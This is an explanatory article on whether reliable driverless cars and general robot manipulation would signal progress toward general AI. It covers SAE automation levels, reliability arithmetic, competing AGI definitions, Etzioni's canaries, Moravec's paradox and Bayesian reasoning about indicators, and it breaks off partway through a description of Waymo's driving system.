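# Reliable self-driving cars and general robot manipulation as signs of progress towards general AI

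## What reliable driving, general manipulation and general AI mean

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that software can drive with nobody at the wheel. A general-purpose robot, still mostly a research goal, would pick up, move and use ordinary objects, which roboticists call manipulation, in homes and workplaces that nobody had arranged for it. General AI, which most of the literature calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of tasks people can. Some AI researchers think that machines dependably doing both driving and manipulation would mean that general AI is close. They treat the two as indicators, meaning achievements that anyone can observe and that should change one's estimate of how near general AI is.

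DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran races for driverless vehicles across the desert in 2004 and 2005 and through a mock town in 2007. Google began a self-driving car project in 2009, and under the name Waymo it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from IIHS, an American road-safety institute. A comparable step for robots came in 2023, when Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a single neural network trained on web images and text and on recordings of robots at work. It turned a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements.

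### The levels of driving automation

The usual vocabulary for driverless cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The standard defines driving as steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. Each level of automation divides this work differently between a person and a machine.

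| Level | What the automation does | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns or brakes for a moment at most | Drives | A car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time | General Motors' Super Cruise |
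| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request | A feature for slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic |
| 4 | Does all the driving in stated conditions and copes with its own failures | Rides as a passenger | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a competent person could drive | Rides as a passenger | None exists |

Level 4 differs from Level 3 in what the car does when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system prompts the person to take over, while a Level 4 system has to reach a safe state on its own, for instance by pulling over, even if its only passenger is asleep.

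Level 4 and Level 5 differ in where this holds. The "stated conditions" of a Level 4 system are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its maker allows it to run, known as its operating domain. A Level 5 car has no such limits, so it could start and finish a trip anywhere in its region of the world, at any hour, on any road that a typically skilled driver could manage. SAE International does let it stop and wait during a white-out snowstorm. As IIHS notes, no Level 5 vehicle exists yet.

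A higher SAE level isn't necessarily harder to achieve, because each level combines two separate matters: who does the driving and under what conditions. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder technical problem. The limits of an operating domain are also an imperfect measure of ability, since a company may leave out a district because it expects little revenue there. Nor does the level measure how well a car drives, so a Level 4 car that crashes every week is still classed as Level 4.

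The useful definition of "reliable driving" for judging AI progress is Level 4 driving over a wide operating domain of ordinary public roads, with a crash rate that compares well with that of human drivers on the same roads. "Self-driving" is too loose a term for this, and SAE International advises against it because people apply it both to cars with no driver and to cars that only assist a driver.

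### A factory cell and a stranger's kitchen

In a car factory, a welding robot works inside a fenced cell. A conveyor brings each body shell to the same spot, facing the same way, and clamps hold it there. The lighting stays constant, and the gate cuts the power if somebody walks in. An engineer can write down nearly everything that will happen in that cell. If something else happens, the robot can stop and wait for a technician, and little is lost except time.

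Nobody can write that list for a stranger's kitchen. The mugs could be in any cupboard, and a child may move the milk between the robot's first look and its reach. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) explains that transparent glass and shiny metal can leave depth cameras with missing or misleading distances, and that the friction of a surface can change without any visible sign. The monograph also gives the example of a drawer that does not open. The drawer may have a latch, it may have jammed, or the robot may have a poor grip on the handle. Each cause calls for a different response, but the robot cannot identify the cause just from the drawer's failure to open. It has to tug gently or look again.

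A kitchen like this is an unstructured setting, meaning that nobody arranged it for the machine, and its objects, people and events vary in ways the machine's designers did not list. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) adds that the real world is "non-repeatable". This affects testing as well as performance, because an engineer cannot rerun the exact scene in which a robot failed.

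Public roads are less structured than a factory cell but more structured than a kitchen. Lane markings, signals and traffic law make most of what happens on a road predictable. The rest includes mattresses on the motorway, police officers waving cars through a red light, and thousands of other events that are each uncommon but together occur often. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail. A taxi company can avoid some of them by narrowing its operating domain, for example by suspending service in snow, which makes the service more reliable but less general. A household robot's maker has less room to do this, because a robot that works only in kitchens its maker has already mapped and tidied doesn't show the general manipulation that researchers propose as an indicator.

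### Capability, reliability and generality

A video of a robot folding a shirt shows capability, meaning that the robot can do the task at least once in that room. Reliability means doing it nearly every time, and generality means doing it in new places and doing new tasks as well. People who make claims about robots and cars often confuse the three, which can differ greatly.

Roboticists usually report reliability as a success rate, the share of attempts that a robot completes by a stated criterion. A high success rate on single actions can still mean a low one on household jobs, which are long chains of small actions. *Physical AI* gives the example of a job with fifty steps that each succeed 98% of the time, independently of one another. The whole job then succeeds with probability 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. To complete the job 99% of the time, the robot could fail at only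 about one step in 5,000.

A robot is much more likely to finish a job if it can recover from its mistakes. Let p be the chance that a step goes right at first, d the chance that the robot notices a failure, and r the chance that one attempt at repair then works. The step ends well with probability p + (1 − p) × d × r. With p at 0.98, d at 0.9 and r at 0.8, the chance of success is 0.9944 for a step and about 76% for the whole job. Raising p to 0.99 with no recovery gives only 61% for the whole job. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. They generously assume that steps fail independently, although a worn gripper or a badly calibrated camera can spoil many steps together. Some failures, such as a smashed glass, also can't be repaired by trying again. Still, the arithmetic explains why a useful machine can come years after an impressive demonstration. A robot that runs all day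 but needs a person to rescue it every hour has not done the job reliably, whatever its success rate with the rescues included.

Generality is harder to quantify. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) grades AI systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults) and by generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). It sorts generality into two classes, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split and proposed five grades based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. For cars and robots, working in new places is different from doing new tasks. A driverless taxi that expands to another city becomes more general in where it can drive, but it still does one task.

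Many tests of generality vary the objects, the positions or the combination of tasks but keep the basic form of the problem the same. Success on them shows that skill transfers within that family of problems, but is little evidence that the machine can handle surprises from outside it. *Physical AI* also warns that the machine's training may already have covered a task that is new to the tester.

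A machine can have a lot of one property and little of another. The welding robot is extremely reliable but has almost no generality. Language models of 2023 were broad but unreliable. Morris and colleagues argued against calling them general AI because a model that can write code or do mathematics but is often wrong has breadth without enough performance. Driverless taxis have become highly reliable at one task in a limited set of places.

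Several authors have adapted the driving levels to general AI, which can cause confusion. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines five levels for robots, which rise with the range of tasks a robot can handle, from a single task to open-ended ones. SAE's levels rise as the human does less of one fixed task, driving, so "Level 4" means something different for a robot than for a car.

### Does general AI include physical work?

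Mark Gubrud included physical work when he used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 and described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which is the meaning the literature has mostly followed.

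Morris and colleagues explicitly limited their definition of general AI to non-physical tasks. A general system must perform a wide range of these, including learning new skills. They held that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for general AI. Their reasons were that most existing definitions concern cognitive tasks and that robotics seemed to lag behind other abilities. The second reason is odd, since a lag in one ability doesn't show that the ability should not count.

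*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason for leaving out physical skills. It defines general AI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", and scores it on ten abilities drawn from the theory behind human intelligence tests, each worth 10%. It excludes motor skills and touch because the aim is to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. Moving a mouse pointer is about the closest any of its tests comes to handling an object. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories, but its inability to handle objects did not lower its score.

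Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, 2026), divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. One of them, generation, covers the production of outputs, which includes controlling "a body or robotic actuators" as well as writing, speaking and operating a computer. Movement therefore counts again, but it is unclear how much. The simplest scoring method in the paper combines all the test results within a faculty, so strong results in writing could offset poor control of a robot.

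Other definitions require physical work. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Their examples included surgeons and truck drivers, so machines would have to do physical work to meet this target. They asked other respondents when machines would outperform human workers at "every task". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the "every task" target by 2047, but of reaching full automation of labor only by 2116, although the two targets look nearly identical.

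Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possibility they raise is that people picture physical manipulation when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks. This may partly explain it, but their data give some reason to doubt it, because respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs, not manual trades, when asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated.

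OpenAI's charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A good deal of valuable work is physical, but it is unclear whether the definition requires physical abilities. Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a hint that the company did not think it did.

Whether physical tasks count towards general AI depends on how the term is defined. This is often confused with the factual question of whether a machine could become generally intelligent without a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) begins its argument for a body by observing that humans and other animals are the only agreed examples of intelligent agents, and all of them have bodies. That is suggestive, but they are also all made of living cells, and the examples alone cannot show which shared feature makes them intelligent. Tan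 and Jaiswal argue more specifically that even abstract planning depends on knowing what is feasible, such as whether a doorway is high enough or a floor will bear the load. But their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, so even if they are right, it does not follow that general AI needs a robot. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds convergent evidence that human concepts rest on bodily experience. It also concludes, sensibly, that the evidence does not establish that every generally intelligent system must have a body.

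The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in a 2026 *Nature* comment that language models already amount to general AI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they cite Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. They also accuse their opponents of anthropocentric bias, a charge that a response in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* called unfair. Hawking's example shows that a mind can do without movement once it has formed, but he had full use of his body until early adulthood, so it doesn't show that a mind can form without movement.

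The choice of definition affects what better cars and robots show about progress towards general AI. Suppose an AI could do every desk job better than the people who hold them, but no robot under its control could load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar house. That system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive definition and so count as general AI. It would not meet the full-automation definition, because loading the dishwasher is work it still couldn't do. Better robots are therefore progress in themselves under the full-automation definition, but can only be evidence of progress under the cognitive one, where they add nothing to the score. The strength of that evidence depends on how the robot does the job. A robot that handles a strange kitchen by working out what it has not seen before is using abilities that the cognitive definition counts, while one that manages only because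 its makers recorded a vast number of dishwashers may be using very few of them.

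## Why these abilities are proposed as signs of general AI

In February 2020, *MIT Technology Review* published "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" by Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who then led the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni included self-driving cars in a short list of achievements that would be warning signs of human-level AI. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reprints the whole article with objections between its paragraphs.

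### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni was tired of speculation about dangerous AI and wanted signs that anyone could check. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground as an early warning of bad air. In an interview later that year, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said that if one of these signs appeared, AI would be a lot closer than people had thought. Until then, human-level AI would remain hypothetical, "decades, maybe even centuries out".

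Besides self-driving cars, Etzioni named a program that can set its own learning problems, an AI doctor that can interview patients and consult colleagues as well as read scans, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantial conversation. His list doesn't include a household robot. He left out the full Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, because he thought a machine that passed it would already be human-level AI. He also left out victories at Go and poker because people had framed those problems and designed the solutions, so he credited them rather than the machine.

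With its unstated steps filled in, his argument about driving has four premises:

1. Driving requires life-and-death decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world full of other people.
2. Existing AI can fail catastrophically when something atypical happens, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
3. A machine that drove as well as a person would therefore have a fundamentally new capability.
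4. A fundamentally new capability is an early warning of wider breakthroughs.

Etzioni argued that human-level driving would be a warning sign of human-level AI. He thought companies should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as the cars reduced accidents, but he deliberately set a higher bar for the warning sign. He did not define human-level driving, so whether today's driverless taxis qualify depends partly on interpretation.

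The third premise is the weak one. In the Stanford interview, Etzioni described the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol as "a human victory". A driverless car could be a human victory in the same sense if its engineers had mapped the streets in advance and prepared the car for one hazard after another. Etzioni put no condition on how the car must work, although he had disqualified AlphaGo because of how it worked.

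Special-purpose engineering has already made driving safer without anything like general intelligence. One example is automatic emergency braking, which uses convolutional networks, a kind of neural network suited to images. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who pioneered these networks, credits the braking systems with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions in Europe.

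Etzioni also claimed that once a canary fell, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The LessWrong reply objected that the warning may come too late to be useful. If an AI doctor or a human-level driver would mean that human-level AI was close, it argued, there was no reason to wait until then to prepare. It compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund a disease-control agency until the first local outbreak. A commenter added that some knowledge is valuable only if it comes early, such as which lines of research are likely to lead to AI that people can use safely.

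A forecaster might call human-level AI close if it were ten years away, yet ten years could be enough time to prepare. "Close" and "ample time" therefore need not be contradictory, although the reply treats them as if they were. For the warning to be useful, it has to come further ahead of human-level AI than the time preparation takes. The reply has the better argument on this point, because preparation might take many years and Etzioni gave no reason to expect a long gap.

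Every proposed indicator involves a trade-off, because tasks that require more of general intelligence give stronger evidence of general AI when completed but less warning that it is coming. A robot that could do any job in any home, including calming a frightened child and dealing with a burst pipe, would be excellent evidence of general AI, but by the reasoning Etzioni applied to the Turing test, it would hardly be a warning.

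### Moravec's paradox

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or match adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when ...". This observation is called Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how robotics lagged behind programs for reasoning. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to such computers, expecting the programs to gather information from the world directly. The best of them took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and they often failed completely. Two decades later Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster-level chess, but a person had to type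 in the moves. Finding and moving the pieces by robot still required "a complex and unreliable machine."

Moravec tried to measure the gap by comparing the retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer-vision programs that did a similar job. He estimated that matching one retina would take a billion calculations a second, and scaled this up to ten trillion for a whole brain. By his estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

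His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain evolved to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. People overlook how hard seeing and moving are because every healthy person, and most animals, can do both.

The paradox on its own compares the difficulty of two kinds of task. To turn it into an argument about indicators, one has to add a claim about order:

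1. Evolution spent far longer on perception and movement than on reasoning, so they are harder to reproduce in a machine.
2. Engineers will generally automate easier abilities before harder ones.
3. By the time machines can perceive and act as well as people, they will therefore have most other human abilities too.

Moravec compared growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In this picture, once machines match people at movement and coordination, few human abilities remain beyond them. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to have enough processing power to match the brain in the 2020s. His 1991 essay also proposed reaching general AI through robots.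 Engineers would first give robots perception and movement, then a simulator for rehearsing their actions, and finally a reasoning program. The result would have "most of the abilities of a human being".

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In the January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he notes that nobody has tested it. A test would need a sample of all tasks, scored for difficulty to people and to machines. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, mostly those where people and machines differ. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and say little about tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Among the tasks that remain, those that are hard for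 people are easy for machines, even if no such pattern holds across tasks in general.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claimed more modestly that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. If so, we can't judge a machine by how hard its task would be for a human. But the flood argument also requires driving or manipulation to be among the last abilities to arrive, which a weak relationship doesn't establish.

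Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as a standard example of Moravec's paradox, until deep learning brought a sudden improvement in object recognition around 2012. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and researchers had worked out most of its scientific basis in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. An ability can seem far off until faster chips make an existing method practical.

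Suppose somebody in 2005 had chosen object recognition as a sign of general AI. The sign would have appeared in about 2013. It would have been wrong to conclude that machines which recognized objects could also plan or reason about them. But the event was still important, because deep learning, the method behind it, went on to transform language processing as well. The breakthrough was informative because the method was broadly useful, and the same may be true of breakthroughs in self-driving cars and robot manipulation.

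Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec accepted that reasoning rests on older abilities to perceive and move, but still treated it as something engineers could build separately. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning. The early successes were in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, whereas reasoning in open domains requires common sense. If he is right, the neat order in the flood argument no longer holds. Although Narayanan does not draw this conclusion, physical skill might then become a better indicator for a different reason, because acting and open-ended reasoning would use some of the same knowledge.

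Another objection starts from Moravec's paradox. If perception and movement are the hardest abilities, AI should master desk work first. General AI in the cognitive sense, which excludes physical tasks, would then arrive before capable household robots, and the robots would only confirm that it had. The flood argument works best for definitions that include physical work, because those are met only when the last ability arrives. Under the cognitive definitions, manipulation is a poor early sign of general AI, and the more firmly one believes the paradox, the poorer it seems. Establishing the order in which abilities have actually arrived requires evidence beyond the paradox itself.

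### Rare situations and common sense

The case for treating reliable driving and general robot manipulation as signs of general AI depends on rare situations. Driving on a familiar road in good weather is mostly routine, as is lifting a mug from a clear table. The argument is that engineers cannot list every rare situation in advance, so a reliable machine must cope with events nobody prepared it for. This requires common sense, which is background knowledge useful across many tasks, such as knowing that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. General AI needs the same knowledge, which AI has long lacked, so a machine that handled rare situations reliably would have acquired a central part of general intelligence.

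Moravec illustrated the lack of common sense with a medical program of his day, which might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Adding facts did not help much, since each new fact could interact with all the others and the number of combinations exploded. LeCun similarly complains that developers can train a language model on common questions, but there is always a long tail of others, and a system that seemed very smart can "look totally stupid" on one of them.

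The argument is sound only if common sense is the only practical way to deal with rare events. A great deal of experience might also be enough, depending on how many kinds of rare event there are and how often each occurs. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average, so that it meets a rare event of some kind every 10,000 miles. After a fleet has driven 500 million miles, it will on average have met all but about 67 of the kinds, and a car will meet a kind that is new to the fleet only once in about 1.5 million miles.

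If there were instead a million kinds of rare event, each a hundred times rarer, a car would still meet one every 10,000 miles. But after the same 500 million miles, the fleet would never have met about 95% of the kinds, and nearly every rare event would still be new. Records of past events can largely replace common sense in the first case but not in the second. These numbers are invented, and real events do not fall into neat categories, but the example shows that a long tail of rare events is evidence that a driver needs general understanding only if the tail is too varied for experience to cover.

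A car can also respond to many different surprises in the same way. It can slow down and stop without knowing whether the object ahead is a mattress, a sofa or a fallen kite. Stopping is not always safe, and a car that stops too often blocks traffic, but a few cautious responses can cover an enormous variety of events. These responses make a car's reliability weaker evidence of common sense, as do a narrower operating domain and advice from a remote human.

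Robots that handle objects have fewer ways to avoid unfamiliar situations than self-driving cars do. A robot that stops whenever it meets an unfamiliar container won't break anything, but it won't put the shopping away either. To do that, it has to find out, often by touch, how the lid opens and how hard it can squeeze. The common-sense argument is therefore stronger for general manipulation than for driving, as long as the robot faces truly unfamiliar objects and nobody helps it.

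Language tests show a risk in using proxies for common sense. Etzioni asked Alexa what to do about a trophy that would not fit in his carry-on bag "because it is too large", and Alexa had no answer. This is a Winograd schema, a puzzle in which a reader must use knowledge of the world to decide what a word such as "it" refers to. A commenter on the LessWrong reply noted that the language model GPT-2 had raised the best machine score on such puzzles from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Another commenter observed that developers are tempted to optimize for a fixed format, so a human-level score would be less impressive than fooling an expert in open conversation. The same risk applies to self-driving cars, which developers can optimize for a limited operating domain.

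### A teenager's twenty hours

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has for years compared machines with learner drivers. In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, he said that a person learns to drive in 15 hours without crashing, while a machine using the trial-and-error methods of the time would "have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) estimated that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The best automated driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, and still drove less reliably than people. In slides for a University of Washington lecture, LeCun (2024) extended the comparison to manipulation, writing that any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table "in one shot".

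The reasoning is that a learner who needs so little practice must already know a lot about how the world works. LeCun thinks machines lack this knowledge, and he lists it among the things still needed for human-level AI, along with memory, reasoning and the ability to plan at several levels of detail. A machine that could learn to drive in 20 hours would therefore probably have this knowledge.

LeCun has in mind a world model, which he describes in the conversation with Manyika as a model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine with a good world model can search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, even in a situation it has never faced. Similarly, a learner driver on a mountain road knows without trying it that turning towards the edge would send the car over. LeCun had hoped that machines would learn such models by predicting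 what happens next in videos, but he found this much harder than predicting text. The next word in a sentence is one of a finite number, whereas a video frame contains countless details that nobody could predict. He now favours systems that discard those details and predict only a simplified description of the scene.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online comment that the comparison is apples and oranges, because the teenager also brings years of life experience. At 15 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has spent about 93,000 hours looking, moving and watching other people before the first lesson. The 20 hours are therefore a little extra training for someone who already knows most of what they need.

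Because the starting points are so different, the figures do not show that the brain learns thousands of times more efficiently than a machine would from the same starting point. This objection does not refute LeCun's main point, though, because he too attributes the teenager's speed to knowledge of the world. The question is whether a machine can acquire similarly reusable knowledge, from any source, and apply it to a new task after a little practice.

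People who cite the 20 hours often overlook that the argument treats the speed of learning, rather than driving itself, as the sign of progress towards general AI. A company that achieves excellent driving after billions of examples has matched the teenager's driving but not her speed of learning. A clumsy robot that learns each new household job from one demonstration may likewise be better evidence of progress than a skilled robot that took a year to train on each job.

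In the Stanford interview, Etzioni agreed that people learn from far less data than deep learning systems do, but he wondered whether machines might take another route to intelligence, as a Boeing 747 flies without resembling a bird. A machine that needs a vast amount of data once, and then learns thousands of jobs quickly, would be general in any sense that matters to its users, unlike one that needs the same amount for every job. LeCun regards human intelligence as highly specialized and dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" for that reason. On his view, driving and table-clearing test abilities that humans happen to have, and machines may be better than people at others.

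### Finding indicators by mapping what depends on what

All these arguments begin with a task that somebody found impressive. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic way to choose tasks. It cites Etzioni's article as an earlier use of the word "canary", but uses the word more narrowly to mean a milestone on which many later ones depend.

Their method is to set a target, such as AI that can do a certain range of work, and ask experts what obstacles remain. The experts should answer only from their own fields. Machine-learning researchers can describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists can name human capacities that machines lack. The organizers then restate each limit as a milestone, so that "current systems forget old tasks when they learn new ones" becomes "a system can learn continually".

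Next, the experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from milestone A to milestone B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, and it can also mean that B is impossible without A. The experts may draw separate maps and merge them through discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, they look for the milestones that matter most to the rest of the map. A milestone counts as a canary if it has many outgoing arrows, which means that it unlocks many others, or if it is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important.

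To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews that Cremer had conducted with 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The target was AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, without the group of experts that the method calls for, and described it as "far from definitive". It yielded three candidates, and neither driving nor manipulation was among them:

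- **Variable-binding**, which requires a machine to break what it perceives into separate, abstract parts and attach symbols to them. A machine with this ability could learn a rule about "the container" and apply it to a jar, a box or a bag.
- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the machine can find, revise and reuse in new tasks.
- **Positing unobservables**, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

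The absence of driving and manipulation from the map is weaker evidence than it may seem. Cremer had asked what prevented machine-learning methods from reaching human-level abilities, so the answers were likely to be about mechanisms rather than jobs. The target was also cognitive, and a group that started with a target that included physical work might well include dexterity in its map. Cremer and Whittlestone also allow that a canary could be an improvement in AI's usefulness for an economically relevant task, so their method does not rule out driving.

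Their map clarifies what kind of sign driving would be. They watch for upstream capabilities such as flexible memory because these would make other advances possible. On their map, flexible memory leads, for example, to learning from changing data and to acting in irregular environments where feedback is slow. Driving is downstream, so it would be a symptom of progress. Few people think that driverless cars would cause general AI, although the money they earned might pay for research. But good driving could show that a machine had learned to posit unobservables (things it can't directly perceive), because a driver needs to guess that a pedestrian intends to cross, or that there may be a cyclist behind the van.

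A sign is informative only if it has few other causes. Reliable self-driving cars would show that machines have flexible memory and a grasp of intentions if driving requires both. But if engineers could also build such cars using detailed maps, hand-built safety rules and a narrow operating domain, an observer couldn't tell which approach they had used. The special-purpose objection to Etzioni is the same point in terms of dependencies.

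Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that people understand future technologies poorly, and that a new finding could add arrows to the map and change which milestones look important. A wrong map might lead people to focus on the wrong research. They still recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing a real one would be worse than watching a few false ones. They also concede that their approach assumes a delay between a canary and what follows, and that some breakthroughs might lead to very rapid progress.

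Narayanan is less worried about delay because he thinks new capabilities spread slowly through society. He notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, which gave governments plenty of time to prepare for the loss of driving jobs. This is a fair reply to the fear that a working prototype will transform the economy in a year, but it is less relevant to the warning that Etzioni wanted. The time it took for driverless taxis to become widespread after the first driverless car does not show how long general AI will take to follow them, and a software system could spread faster than a fleet of vehicles.

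### How far an indicator should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. In its odds form, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is that general AI is near, say within ten years, and the starting estimate is 20%, the old odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

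Suppose the estimated chance that general AI is near is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a milestone in driving or manipulation arrives. If the milestone was twice as likely to arrive if general AI is near as if it is not, the odds double to 2 to 4 and the estimate rises to 33%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 4 and the estimate rises to 23%. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the milestone was if general AI is near, which neither its difficulty nor its usefulness determines.

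A simple model shows how special-purpose engineering weakens the milestone as a sign of general AI. Let s be the chance that such engineering reaches the milestone by a given date, whether or not general AI is near. Let g be the chance that general methods reach it by then if general AI is near, and assume they cannot if it is not. If the two routes are independent, the probability of reaching the milestone by that date is s + g(1 − s) when general AI is near and s when it is not. The table sets g at 20%.

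| Chance that special-purpose engineering succeeds (s) | Chance of the milestone if general AI is near | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the milestone, from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24% | 4.8 | 55% |
| 17% | 34% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.02 | 20% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As a milestone becomes easier to reach with a special-purpose system, it becomes more likely to be reached but weaker evidence of progress towards general AI. This is a reason to expect driving to be a weaker sign than manipulation in unfamiliar homes, since a company can much more easily restrict the conditions a car drives in.

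An observer who knows how the machine works can make a better estimate than one who knows only what it achieved. If general methods produced the milestone, the estimate should rise a great deal. If special-purpose engineering did everything, the estimate in this model falls slightly, from 20% to about 17%, because general methods could have produced the milestone and did not.

The absence of a milestone is evidence too. Suppose it has a 70% chance of still being missing on some date if general AI is near, and a 90% chance if it is not. If we initially put the probability that general AI is near at 20%, the milestone's absence on that date lowers it to (0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 16%. If the milestone had arrived by then, the probability would have risen to about 43%. Absence changes the probability less because it was the more likely outcome whether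 or not general AI is near.

That small reduction does not support Etzioni's claim that human-level AI is merely hypothetical while the canaries live. The claim would be justified only if the milestone were almost certain to come before general AI. If there were only a 10% chance that the milestone would still be missing with general AI near, and a 90% chance otherwise, its absence would reduce the estimated chance that general AI is near from 20% to about 3%. But general AI might arrive first without a body. Someone who thinks capable robots could easily lag behind might put the chance of their absence at 88% with general AI near and 90% otherwise, in which case their absence would lower the estimate only to 19.6%.

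Self-driving cars and robot manipulation also should not count as two independent signs without further argument. One advance, such as a better way to learn from video, could improve both at once. Suppose each sign has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the two are independent given whether general AI is near, seeing both would raise the probability that it is near from 20% to 50%. If they always arrive together, seeing both would raise it only to 33%, the same as seeing one.

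## How driving systems and robot models work, and how general they are

A milestone in driving or household robotics is weaker evidence of progress towards general AI if it depends on special-purpose engineering, so the design of these systems matters as well as their performance. The most important considerations are where a system's knowledge comes from and how much of it would still be useful in another city, robot body or job.

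### A cyclist swings out around a van

Suppose a driverless car is moving down a city street at 25 miles an hour, or about 11 metres a second. Thirty metres ahead, a cyclist is about to swing around a parked van into the car's lane. The car will reach the van in less than three seconds.

Waymo described the system that would handle this in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The car's cameras pick up colours and signs. Its lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the shape and distance of the van and the bicycle. Its radar measures speed and works through fog and heavy rain. A neural network combines these signals over time and outputs a list of objects with their positions, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that encode details without predefined labels.

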